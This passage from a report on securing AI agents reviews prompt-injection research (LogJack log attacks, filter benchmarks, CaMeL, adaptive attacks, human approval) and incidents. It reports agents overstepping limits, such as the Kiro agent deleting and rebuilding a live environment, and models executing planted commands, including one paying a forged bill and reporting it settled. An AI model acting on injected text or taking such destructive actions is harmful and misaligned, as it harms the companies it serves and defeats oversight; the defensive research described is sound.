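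Shah wrote 42 texts and placed them in logs and similar records on AWS. Ten were harmless controls. The other 32 contained attacks meant to widen permissions, steal data, change settings or create new resources, and six of them were meant to run the attacker's own code. Some attacks were obvious, while others looked like a company's standard repair instructions, with made-up document numbers.

Eight models each read every text five times under each of three prompts, giving 160 attack trials per model and prompt. The "active" prompt said that the agent could investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt added that it should report its findings and not carry out fixes. The "encouraged" prompt told it to carry out a fix as soon as it found one. The test software intercepted every command, so none ran.

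| Model | Ran the attacker's exact command, active | The same, passive | Ran any dangerous command, active | Ran a dangerous command on harmless texts, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
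| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Attack success rates ranged from 86.2% to zero across the eight models. This suggests that training can make models far more resistant, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any particular kind of hardening, because the models differ in many other ways. Zero successes in 160 trials is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%.

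Models sometimes noticed an attack and still acted unsafely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the attack in 115 of its 160 active trials, yet in 31 trials it ran some dangerous command of its own. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged a text as suspicious, removed the web address that would have received stolen data, and then ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting in a live system.

Shah attributes the Claude models' own dangerous commands to the planted text. The harmless control texts support this for Sonnet, which ran no dangerous commands on them, but not for Opus, which ran dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless texts (18%) than on attacks (15.6%). Llama ran dangerous commands on 44% of the harmless texts, so it would be a risky choice for this job even if nobody attacked it.

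Telling the agents not to act worked well. Under the passive prompt, only Llama ran the attacker's exact command in more than 2% of trials. The instruction is easy to add, but it also prevents the automatic repairs that the company may have wanted the agent for. A model can also ignore the instruction, as Llama did in 30% of trials.

Encouraging the agents to act mostly made the results worse. In the six attacks that tried to run the attacker's code, GPT-4o ran it in 22 of 30 trials under the active prompt and 28 under the encouraged prompt. Llama's count fell from 29 to 19, for no obvious reason. Neither Claude model ran the code under any of the prompts.

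### How the cloud vendors' filters did

Shah also used four filters to check everything the agents read. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged only the most obvious of the 32 attacks. Google's Model Armor flagged none. An open-source filter from ProtectAI flagged one attack and one harmless control.

The paper reports that the fourth filter, from Amazon Bedrock, does not inspect tool results. Its conclusion that log formatting defeats the filters of all three major cloud providers therefore overstates the case against AWS, since the formatting can't have defeated a filter that never scanned the text. The result for the customer is still much the same, because the attack reaches the model unless something else checks the text first.

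According to Shah, all the filters detected the same attacks without the surrounding log. The log probably made the attacks harder to detect because its timestamps and error codes make a planted command look routine, while the filters had learned from blunt attacks, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Shah gives no detection rates for this comparison, so it is hard to tell how much detection improved without the log. Shah also reports partial success from checking the agent's commands instead of what it reads, but again gives no rates.

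The study has several limits. It is a preprint by one author, who wrote all the attacks by hand, and 32 texts for one kind of agent is a small sample. Even if the texts were a random sample of such attacks, a filter that caught none of them could still have a true detection rate of about 9%. The filters recorded their verdicts but blocked nothing, so the study measures detection, not how much harm blocking would have prevented. Shah also used unvalidated text patterns to decide which commands were dangerous. Shah works for Amazon, which competes with Google and Microsoft, but states in the paper that the work was independent of that job.

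The tests ran on 9 and 10 April 2026, so the results describe the filters at that time. Shah reported the problem to both Google and Microsoft. Google replied that bypasses of its safety filters were out of scope for its reward programme, however serious. In 2025 Microsoft had announced Spotlighting, a feature that it says helps Prompt Shields detect indirect injections, but Shah doesn't mention whether the test used it. The benchmark is public, so a company that relies on one of these filters can run the attacks against the current version, which is a much better guide than the April figures.

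### Filters on tool results

A larger study suggests that LogJack's main finding isn't limited to logs. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen openly available prompt injection filters, not including the cloud vendors' own, on what tools return to agents. Two of the three test sets came from simulated agents in AgentDojo, which includes office and banking tasks, and τ-bench, which covers customer service. The third, BIPIA, contains attacks inserted into emails, tables and code.

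For the two sets with agents, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without a model, which gave results known to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data and replayed the same calls, so any result that changed must have contained the attack. To compare detectors fairly, Liu adjusted each detector's threshold separately for each set so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts, then counted the attacks it caught. The table shows five of the fifteen detectors. Its last column gives false alarms at their default settings.

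| Detector | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA | False alarms by default, AgentDojo / τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% / 0.7% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% / 46.2% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% / 0.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% / 4.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% / 11.0% |

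A company that chose its detector by BIPIA scores would pick PIGuard, which caught almost nothing on AgentDojo. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) used BIPIA and reported good results for PIGuard. Liu traced PIGuard's high BIPIA score to its published training data, which includes 1,116 examples from BIPIA. The attacks in Liu's test weren't among them, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of document.

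Training on an attack didn't help PIGuard catch it in a new setting. Its training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs did best on both sets of agent tasks without having trained on any of their attacks, probably because its training examples looked like tool results. This is consistent with LogJack, where the filters caught attacks presented alone but missed them inside logs.

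False alarm rates were much more consistent across benchmarks than detection rates. Detectors that often flagged harmless results on AgentDojo mostly did so on τ-bench too. But their false alarm rates on ordinary writing did not predict their rates on these benchmarks. One ProtectAI detector flagged 1.2% of harmless business emails, 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo results and 66.9% of those from τ-bench. PIGuard classified a message saying only that a password had been updated as an attack, with complete confidence. At its default setting, it would have interrupted about 60% of AgentDojo's tasks with no attacker present.

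When attacks are rare, even a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the invoice assistant reads 10,000 documents a month and ten of them contain attacks. A filter that catches 82% of attacks will find about eight. It will also flag about 100 harmless documents, so more than nine in ten of its alarms will be false.

A company can measure false alarms on its own agent's tool results without inventing any attacks, and Liu recommends doing so before choosing a filter.

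### Other comparisons, including those by sellers

Three other studies show how widely error rates vary. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three open filters on 13 datasets ranging from harmful requests to prompt injection. Its main aim was to predict when a filter is wrong. All three authors work at Microsoft, which sells competing filters, but they didn't test Microsoft's products. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters on harmful content. Google's ShieldGemma filters and Meta's LlamaGuard-2 blocked safe content much more often than they let unsafe content through, while PolyGuard-8B kept both error rates below 10% on prompts. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, compared the AWS, Google and Microsoft filters. Higher sensitivity settings on the AWS and Google products caught more malicious prompts but also blocked more harmless ones.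 Microsoft's filter did worse than either of them at its lowest setting.

*PromptArmor* (2025) tests its developers' own method, which prompts a general language model to find and remove injected text. On AgentDojo, the method rarely missed injected text or flagged clean text when it used GPT-4.1, but it made many errors with the older GPT-3.5. A capable model may therefore be a much better filter than a small specialised one, though it is slower and more expensive. Somebody other than the developers should repeat the test on other data.

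In four more comparisons, companies tested their own filters against competitors' products. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DKnownAI Guard, the product their paper promotes, against filters from AWS, Microsoft and Lakera. They used 1,018 prompts, of which they judged 166 harmless.

| Test | Filter | Attacks or harmful content missed | False alarms |
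|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (competing seller) | AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 12.8% | 10.2% |
| | Azure Content Safety | 16.1% | 14.5% |
| | Lakera Guard | 4.7% | 12.7% |
| | DKnownAI Guard (their own) | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| Faulkner and colleagues (Microsoft, a competing seller) | Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 59% | 10% |
| | Qwen3Guard 8B | 46% | 7% |
| | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 49% | 6% |
| *TRACE*, prompts only | PolyGuard-8B | 9.6% | 9.1% |
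| *PromptArmor* (developers' own test) | With GPT-4.1 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| | With GPT-3.5 | 15.7% | 11.2% |

DKnownAI came first on both measures, but on false alarms it beat AWS by only one prompt, correctly passing 150 harmless prompts to AWS's 149. The harmless prompts were unusually hard to classify because Li and colleagues took them from collections of attacks and relabelled them. The false-alarm rates are therefore probably higher than a company would see on ordinary messages.

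Sellers disagree about how large the gaps are. Azure's filter caught 13 percentage points fewer attacks than DKnownAI's product in DKnownAI's own test, and 59 points fewer than NeuralTrust's product in a NeuralTrust test that compared them at equal false-alarm rates. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the seller Enkrypt AI, reports F1 scores for Azure of 0.82 on one set of attacks and 0.01 on another. F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and combine misses with false alarms. Alice ranked its own filter first, with 5.4% false alarms, and described mixed results for AWS and Microsoft.

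The sellers' tests are still useful where they agree with each other and with Wavestone's. Azure's filter caught fewer attacks than AWS's in the tests by DKnownAI, NeuralTrust and Wavestone, and it scored lower on all five of Enkrypt's attack sets. But it scored higher than AWS's on all five of Enkrypt's sets of harmless prompts. On one of those, a popular collection of ordinary ChatGPT prompts, AWS's filter scored only 0.11. Part of the difference between the two may therefore be that AWS's filter flags prompts more readily.

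Kumar and colleagues also tested NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which beat AWS's filter on four of the five attack sets. But they ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, so the result is weak evidence about the filter models NVIDIA supplies.

In DKnownAI's test, which consisted mostly of attacks sent as prompts, Azure's filter caught 84% of what it should have. In LogJack, it caught one attack in 32. The tests used different attacks, so they aren't directly comparable, but such a large difference suggests that a filter's score on prompts is a poor guide to how well it catches attacks in text that an agent reads through its tools. Attackers who can adapt to a particular defence have also repeatedly beaten filters that did well against fixed attacks, so Liu treats detection rates like these as upper limits.

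### Why adding filters helps less than expected

If one filter misses some attacks, the obvious remedy is to add more. Suppose a company uses three filters, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

$$0.10 \times 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. But if all three miss the same attacks, adding the second and third achieves nothing, and 10% still get through. The same three filters could therefore let through ten attacks in 10,000 or a thousand, and their separate scores don't tell us which.

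LogJack shows how filters can miss the same attacks. Suppose half of the attacks on a company arrive as plain prompts, which all three filters catch, and half arrive inside logs, which all three miss. Each filter then misses 50% of attacks, and because they miss the same ones, 50% get past all three. Multiplying the three miss rates would give only 12.5%.

For two filters with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share that both miss is

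$$P_{\text{both}} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. When $\rho$ is 0, only the first term is left and the rates simply multiply. With two 10% filters and a correlation of 0.43, the result is 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09, or about 4.9%, which is nearly five times what multiplying predicts.

A correlation of that size is realistic. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested several language models and a set of 174 fixed text patterns on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should be blocked. Two of the models each missed 10.5% of the bad actions. If their errors were independent, the share missed by both would have been 1.1%, but it was 5.2%. Adding a third model from the same company, which missed 17% by itself, lowered the share missed by all of them to 4.6%, about 25 times the 0.19% expected if their errors were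 independent.

Yang also calculates how many independent layers would do as well as a given combination. Those three judges did as well as about 1.5 independent layers. If three filters that each miss 10% of attacks overlapped to the same degree, together they would miss about 3.4%, compared with 0.1% for three independent filters. Choosing models from different companies helped little.

Combining different kinds of check worked much better. The text patterns alone missed 13.4% of the bad actions. Together with one of the judges that missed 10.5%, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if the two failed independently. Yang says only that the test found no link between their failures, not that none exists. The study also didn't include attacks adapted to get past the checks. On a set of actions that the patterns weren't written for, including many that involved cloud accounts and passwords,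 they missed 52.9%.

Meta's own test of its filters gives a similar picture for two model-based layers of different kinds. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, applied them to recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models, all with the same style of attack. Without filters, 17.6% of attacks succeeded. With Prompt Guard 2, which scans incoming text, the figure was 7.5%. With a larger model that checks whether the agent is still doing what the user asked, it was 2.9%. Separately, then, the two layers let through about 43% and 16% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If their failures were independent, the combined rate would be

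$$17.6\% \times 0.43 \times 0.16 \approx 1.2\%$$

The measured rate was 1.75%, which is higher than it would be if the two layers failed independently. It is still a 90% reduction, so the second layer was worth adding. However, the agents completed 42.7% of their ordinary tasks instead of 47.7%, so the filters interrupted about one in ten of the tasks that would have succeeded.

Adding filters can also increase false alarms, because any one filter can stop a harmless task. Three filters that each flag 1% of harmless texts will together flag about 3% if their mistakes are independent, and 1% if they always make the same ones. Independence therefore makes a combination better at catching attacks but more annoying to use. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that estimates based on tests of single layers were too low, both for how many attacks get past the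 whole combination and for how many harmless tasks it refuses.

A customer also needs to know whether a test counts a bad action as caught when the filter refers it to a person. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of bad actions if "ask a person" counted as a catch, but 9.8% if it didn't. The lower figure is right only if someone is there to answer and answers correctly.

When Yang added more patterns to the fixed set, the set's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the model judges were already catching every additional bad action that it caught, so the combination was no safer. Before buying another filter, a company should therefore find out which attacks the new filter catches that its existing ones miss.

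## Do permission limits, isolation and human approval work better?

Controls that limit what an agent can do have held up much better than filters when researchers let the attacker adapt. But the strictest controls also stop the agent from doing much of its ordinary work. Customers then have to loosen the rules or have a person approve the agent's requests, and people don't read every request closely.

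### What a control outside the model can guarantee

AWS writes of fixed controls outside the agent that "Model manipulation cannot bypass these controls." In a narrow sense this is right. If every tool call goes through the policy engine and a rule forbids payments above $500, no wording in an invoice will get $700 paid. Let $F$ be the set of calls that the rules forbid and $H$ the set of calls that would do harm. The engine stops every harmful call in $F$, which leaves

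$$H \setminus F$$

or the harmful calls that no rule forbids, such as paying a forged bill for $90. An attacker who controls the model can still make any of those.

The guarantee also fails if some calls can avoid the engine. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a system in which every operation needs a valid cryptographic signature and must comply with the customer's policies. Rajagopalan, who works for the security company MACAW, and Rao report that the system caught every violation in 174 of their own test cases, with no false alarms. They state their assumption that attackers can't get around the software interfaces where the checks run. They also leave the policies to the customer. If the finance department never writes one, only the company-wide policy applies to its payments.

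### CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, goes further than a payment limit because it also controls where data can flow. One of its designers, Christoph Kern, co-wrote Google's paper on secure agents. For the invoice assistant, it would work roughly like this:

1. A model that sees the employee's request, but none of the invoices, writes a short program: open each invoice, find the order, compare the amounts, pay.
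2. A second model reads each invoice and returns the details that the program asks for. It can't call any tools.
3. The software that runs the program keeps track of where each value came from, so an account number from an invoice counts as untrusted.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the origin of the values. It might refuse to send money to an account number that came from an untrusted file.

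A hidden line about gift cards can't add a purchase, because the program was complete before any model read the invoice.

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark from some of the same people. It gives an agent a user's task in a simulated bank, workplace chat, travel service or office, and plants an instruction in a tool's output. Its two main scores are the share of user tasks that the agent completes and the share of cases in which the planted instruction succeeds (*Only What You've Signed up For*, 2026).

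*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) introduces an alternative to CaMeL called Randori and compares the two on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. The researchers ran each task three times without an attack, then paired it with nine different attacks. Some of CaMeL's attack runs didn't finish, so the table excludes them.

| System | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 239 of 240 |
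| | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 231 of 231 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75%) | 430 of 432 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (65%) | 432 of 432 |

CaMeL let through five of 622 attacks with its policies off. With them on, it let through none of 588 but completed only about half as many tasks. Most of its protection therefore came from writing the program first. In 97 of the 144 pairs of tasks and attacks, the attack needed a step that the program would normally never contain. For example, a planted request to transfer money fails if the user only asked for a summary of recent spending.

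Two of the five successful attacks got around this. The user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the agent wrote a program that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained.

The perfect scores are also less conclusive than they look. Randori blocked all 141 of the harder attack runs with MiMo-v2.5, but these were three repetitions of only 47 pairs. *The LLMbda Calculus* calculates that such a result is compatible with a true blocking rate as low as 92.4%. The paper also reports flaws in CaMeL's software. If the program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the software began treating the value as trusted, so a fixed rule that checks this label could fail to stop a bad payment.

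CaMeL also costs more to run because it uses more tokens, the fragments of text for which model providers usually charge. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

Both attacks that beat Randori were runs of the same case, which is similar to the forged invoice in the opening example. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but an attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori allowed the payment because its programs can declare a value trusted when a task requires it. Removing that ability blocked the attack but also made it impossible to pay a bill from a file. CaMeL's designers treat this type of attack as outside the scope of their defence.

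### When attackers adapt

Most results on AgentDojo use the same few attack texts, which a defence can learn to recognise. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model to rewrite the attacks over six rounds. The model received the success rate of each version but no information about which defence it faced. The paper tested ten defences on 57 tasks and 389 combinations of task and attack. The table shows two filters and the four defences that restrict actions or data.

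| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o-mini | Fixed attacks that worked | Adapted attacks that worked | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4-mini | Adapted attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 71.9% | 4.6% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
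| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |

These results are good evidence for AWS's advice to start with controls outside the model. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adapted ones on GPT-4o-mini, while none of the four restrictive defences let through more than 8%. Progent limits the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, and ROPE accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace the value back to the user. Rewording an attack doesn't change whether a tool call fits the request or where a value came from. DRIFT partly relies on a model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the task, and adapted attacks worked against it more than twice as often as fixed ones.

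Ma and colleagues describe one successful adapted attack on PIGuard in detail, and it also uses a forged bill. The unadapted version contained an obvious order to the AI assistant, which PIGuard removed. The adapted version read like an ordinary bill with new payment details, so PIGuard passed it unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker and reported that the bill was settled.

Attacks can also succeed more often when the user's request is open-ended. With PIGuard in place on GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks worked in 54.2% of cases where the user let outside text, such as a to-do list on a website, decide the action, and in 17.3% of cases where the request specified everything. The restrictive defences mostly avoided this pattern, although on another model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, attacks got past Progent in 5 of the 24 open-ended cases. A company can make its assistant safer at no cost by having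 employees ask for "invoices from these four suppliers" instead of "whatever is in the inbox".

A strict control can add less protection to a model that already resists attacks. With no defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 40 of the 57 tasks, and 7 of the 389 adapted attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, it completed only 23 tasks, and 2 attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues ran everything once and warn against relying on small differences, so the drop of five attacks may be partly luck, but the drop of 17 tasks is harder to attribute to chance. The trade-off could still be worthwhile for an agent that can move money out of a bank account, because a single successful attack could empty it.

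The reruns of CaMeL described here all come from groups with a rival system. Four of the six people who wrote *AutoDojo*, for example, also designed ROPE. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked every attack on GPT-4o-mini but more than halved the number of ordinary tasks completed, while the paper's own system completed slightly more tasks than an undefended agent. The groups' interests make the exact figures less trustworthy, but they used different models and tasks and still found the same trade-off between blocking attacks and completing tasks.

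### Who writes the rules?

Restrictions are only as good as their rules, and some experiments assume the rules are correct. *Only What You've Signed up For* reports that its system let through no adapted attacks on AgentDojo, but the researchers used "oracle" policies, meaning they gave the system correct rules for each task. This shows that the enforcement works, but customers would still have to write equally good rules themselves.

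A simple limit can still help a lot, however. In one of AgentDojo's own defences, a model reads the user's request and chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the results for 76 tasks, using an older version of GPT-4o and fixed attacks. With limited tools, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time and the agent completed 69.7% of its ordinary tasks, about as many as with no defence. An injection filter had a similar attack rate, 7.9%, but the agent completed only 42.1% of its tasks. Limiting the tools wouldn't stop the forged bill, because the agent needs the payment tool for its job.

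Rules that suit one set of tasks can fail badly on another. Progent only slightly reduced task completion on AgentDojo, but Ma and colleagues also tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark of less predictable tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of those tasks without a defence, 43.3% with ROPE and 6.7% with Progent. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because that would have required writing extensive new policies. AgentDyn's designers had tried it and reported that no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks either. An attack rate by itself is a poor reason to choose a defence, because a defence can stop every attack by preventing the agent from doing anything.

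*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) explains why complete rules are hard to write. A travel-booking agent's rules, for example, would need to list every destination a customer might reasonably ask about. The paper proposes learning the rules from a trial period instead, in which software records normal tool calls and later permits similar ones. This method assumes that nobody attacks the agent during the trial. It can also block rare inputs, which might include an annual insurance bill. The invoice assistant would then be unable to pay that bill until a person corrected the rule.

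These experiments support the idea behind AWS's policy engine, NVIDIA's OpenShell and the engine that Google describes. They didn't test the products themselves, so they don't show how well any particular one works. AWS's mathematical proofs about Firecracker, its virtual-machine software, don't cover a customer's settings. Even a flawless virtual machine would not narrow the broad default permissions that Unit 42 found in AWS's starter toolkit.

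The experiments also provide almost no evidence about sandboxes. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, and its attacks involve misusing those tools, not breaking out of the computer that runs them. The closest result is for IsolateGPT, which keeps an agent's applications apart and gives each few permissions. *AgentSys* reports that IsolateGPT blocked every attack but more than halved the number of ordinary tasks completed. Testing a sandbox properly would mean running hostile code inside it and checking which files and network addresses the code could reach.

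### Do people read what they approve?

Asking a person for approval can recover tasks that a strict policy blocks. In the banking tests, CaMeL's policies caused it to fail 14 of 48 runs with one model and 16 with the other. If approval could recover all of those, around three tasks in ten would require it. The invoice assistant would have to ask more often, because every payment uses details from an invoice. It could ask much less often if it looked up account numbers in the company's own supplier database.

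AWS warns that reviewers with too many requests will approve them by reflex, and developers' accounts suggest that this already happens. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Running a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so careful code review won't catch it.

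Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This is most likely because heavy users hear about more incidents and also see more approval requests, but the survey isn't enough to confirm this. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so 61% isn't a reliable estimate for developers in general.

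In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub over about seven months in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers left 1.01 comments per review in their earliest reviews and 0.79 in their latest.

The agents may have improved, as all four main ones were updated during the period. Yu and colleagues have some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. Better agents should have raised approval for all reviewers at about the same time, but a reviewer's own experience predicted approval much better than the date did. The proposed changes also didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. But a reviewer who has learned that an agent is reliable would also approve more and comment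 less, and might be right to. Without knowing how many faults got through, we can't tell whether reviewers were careless or their trust was justified.

These are also reviews of finished code, which people can read at leisure. A permission request interrupts someone waiting for the agent to continue, so their attention may fade faster. Neither study measured how often people approve something harmful, the figure a company needs most. A company could measure this by occasionally inserting fake harmful requests, such as a payment to an unknown account, and counting how many reviewers approve them.

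AWS and Díaz and colleagues both recommend saving approval for actions with serious consequences. This fits the evidence better than NVIDIA's workspace design, which has a person review every change to a company system. Whether it reduces losses depends on where the losses are. Let $s$ be the share of potential losses that comes from the actions a person still reviews. Let $c_{\text{few}}$ be the share of those losses that the person prevents when there are few requests, and $c_{\text{all}}$ the share of all losses they would prevent if they had to review everything. Reserving approval is better when

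$$s\,c_{\text{few}} > c_{\text{all}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer who checks only the 50 largest payments each month prevents 80% of the potential losses from those payments, while a reviewer who checks all 1,000 payments prevents 20% of all potential losses. If the 50 largest carry 60% of the potential losses, reviewing only those prevents 48% of the total, compared with 20% from reviewing everything. If they carry less than 25%, reviewing everything prevents more. An attacker who requests only small payments lowers that share, which is another reason to have a cumulative spending limit.

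Neither Wu and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested whether people pay closer attention when they get fewer requests. It is reasonable to expect this, because earlier research cited by Wu and colleagues found that people pay less attention to warnings as the warnings are repeated.

A person can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stepping in when needed. Wu and colleagues also cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to supervising this way. This can be sensible when actions are easy to undo, as edits to code usually are, but it is a poor way to supervise payments, which may go through before anyone interrupts.

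### What a clean record proves

AWS's proposal that agents should earn their autonomy would reduce the number of requests over time. The earlier calculation for 300 correct invoices used an approximation. The exact upper bound on the error rate, with 95% confidence, after $n$ correct actions in a row is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This gives 0.99% after 300 actions and 0.10% after 3,000. A company that pays 1,000 invoices a month would need three months to reach 3,000, and its record would still be compatible with a rate of one wrong payment a month.

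Some agents will also pass by luck. An agent that gets 1% of invoices wrong has about a 5% chance of handling 300 correctly in a row. If a company tests 20 such agents, about one should pass, and it will be no better than the others. But a company that requires a longer perfect record will reject many good agents. An agent with an error rate of 0.1%, lower than that of many accounts departments, has only about a 5% chance of handling 3,000 invoices without a mistake.

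Both bounds assume that future actions come from the same process as past ones. A model update breaks that assumption, because the record belongs to the old model. In Ma and colleagues' tests, agents using Progent completed between 57.9% and 78.9% of the same tasks, depending on the model. Those models came from different companies. An update would usually change less, but the company can't know how much without testing. It can keep its 300 old invoices and run the new model on them in a simulation, without moving any money. This takes an afternoon and restores some of the evidence, but only for invoices like the old ones.

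A new tool, such as one for reordering stock, adds actions that the record doesn't cover. It can also make mistakes in the old job more serious. An agent that misread an invoice could previously only report a shortage, but now it might order the goods again.

The calculation is least reliable against an attacker, because the bound describes an average over ordinary invoices and an attacker picks the invoices most likely to fool the agent. On GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter stopped all 389 fixed attacks, which gives an upper bound of about 0.8% on the attack success rate. Even that bound was optimistic, because the cases overlapped. When the attacks were adapted, 28% of them succeeded. Stopping more fixed attacks would have lowered the bound without making the filter any better against the adapted ones. A $500 payment limit doesn't depend on the agent's record, so it still holds when the model,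 the tools or the invoices change.

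## What do recorded incidents show about the frameworks?

When agents have done real damage at work, it was usually because they had more access than their jobs needed. All four vendors warn about this, so their advice at least addresses the right problem. The incidents give less support to the idea that a fixed boundary will hold once someone has set it up. In two of the best-documented cases, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, the way out was through a service that the boundary allowed.

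Some of the recorded incidents involved real damage or an actual attacker. In others, researchers reported a flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it, which shows that a control could fail but not that anyone was harmed. The most dramatic cases began as AI companies' own laboratory tests.

### Agents that deleted things

In mid-December 2025, AWS's cost-reporting service, Cost Explorer, went down for 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, AWS's coding agent, make changes, and it decided to delete and rebuild the environment. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and the engineer didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

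Amazon disputes this account and blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or without one. It calls the interruption brief, without giving a duration, and says no customers enquired about it. It denies the newspaper's claim that a second outage affected AWS.

The dispute matters less for judging the frameworks than for Amazon's reputation, because both sides agree that the permissions were too broad. AWS tells customers that they are responsible for whatever an agent does with full administrative powers, and in this incident AWS was in the customer's position. Afterwards it made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This resembles its later advice that a person should at first decide on every high-consequence action. At the time of the outage, AWS had a new scoping matrix but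 did not yet have its four principles.

It's hard to say how much a required approval would have helped. The studies of coding agents described earlier didn't measure how often people approve something harmful, but Anthropic has. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a Japanese article on accidents with coding agents, reports that Anthropic swapped one approval request in each of 1,053 testers' sessions for an obviously dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the commands, although Anthropic has an interest in that comparison. A colleague who reviews a change to a production system has more time than someone clicking through prompts, so peer review would probably do better than 13.6%, but it might still have missed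 the problem with Kiro's plan.

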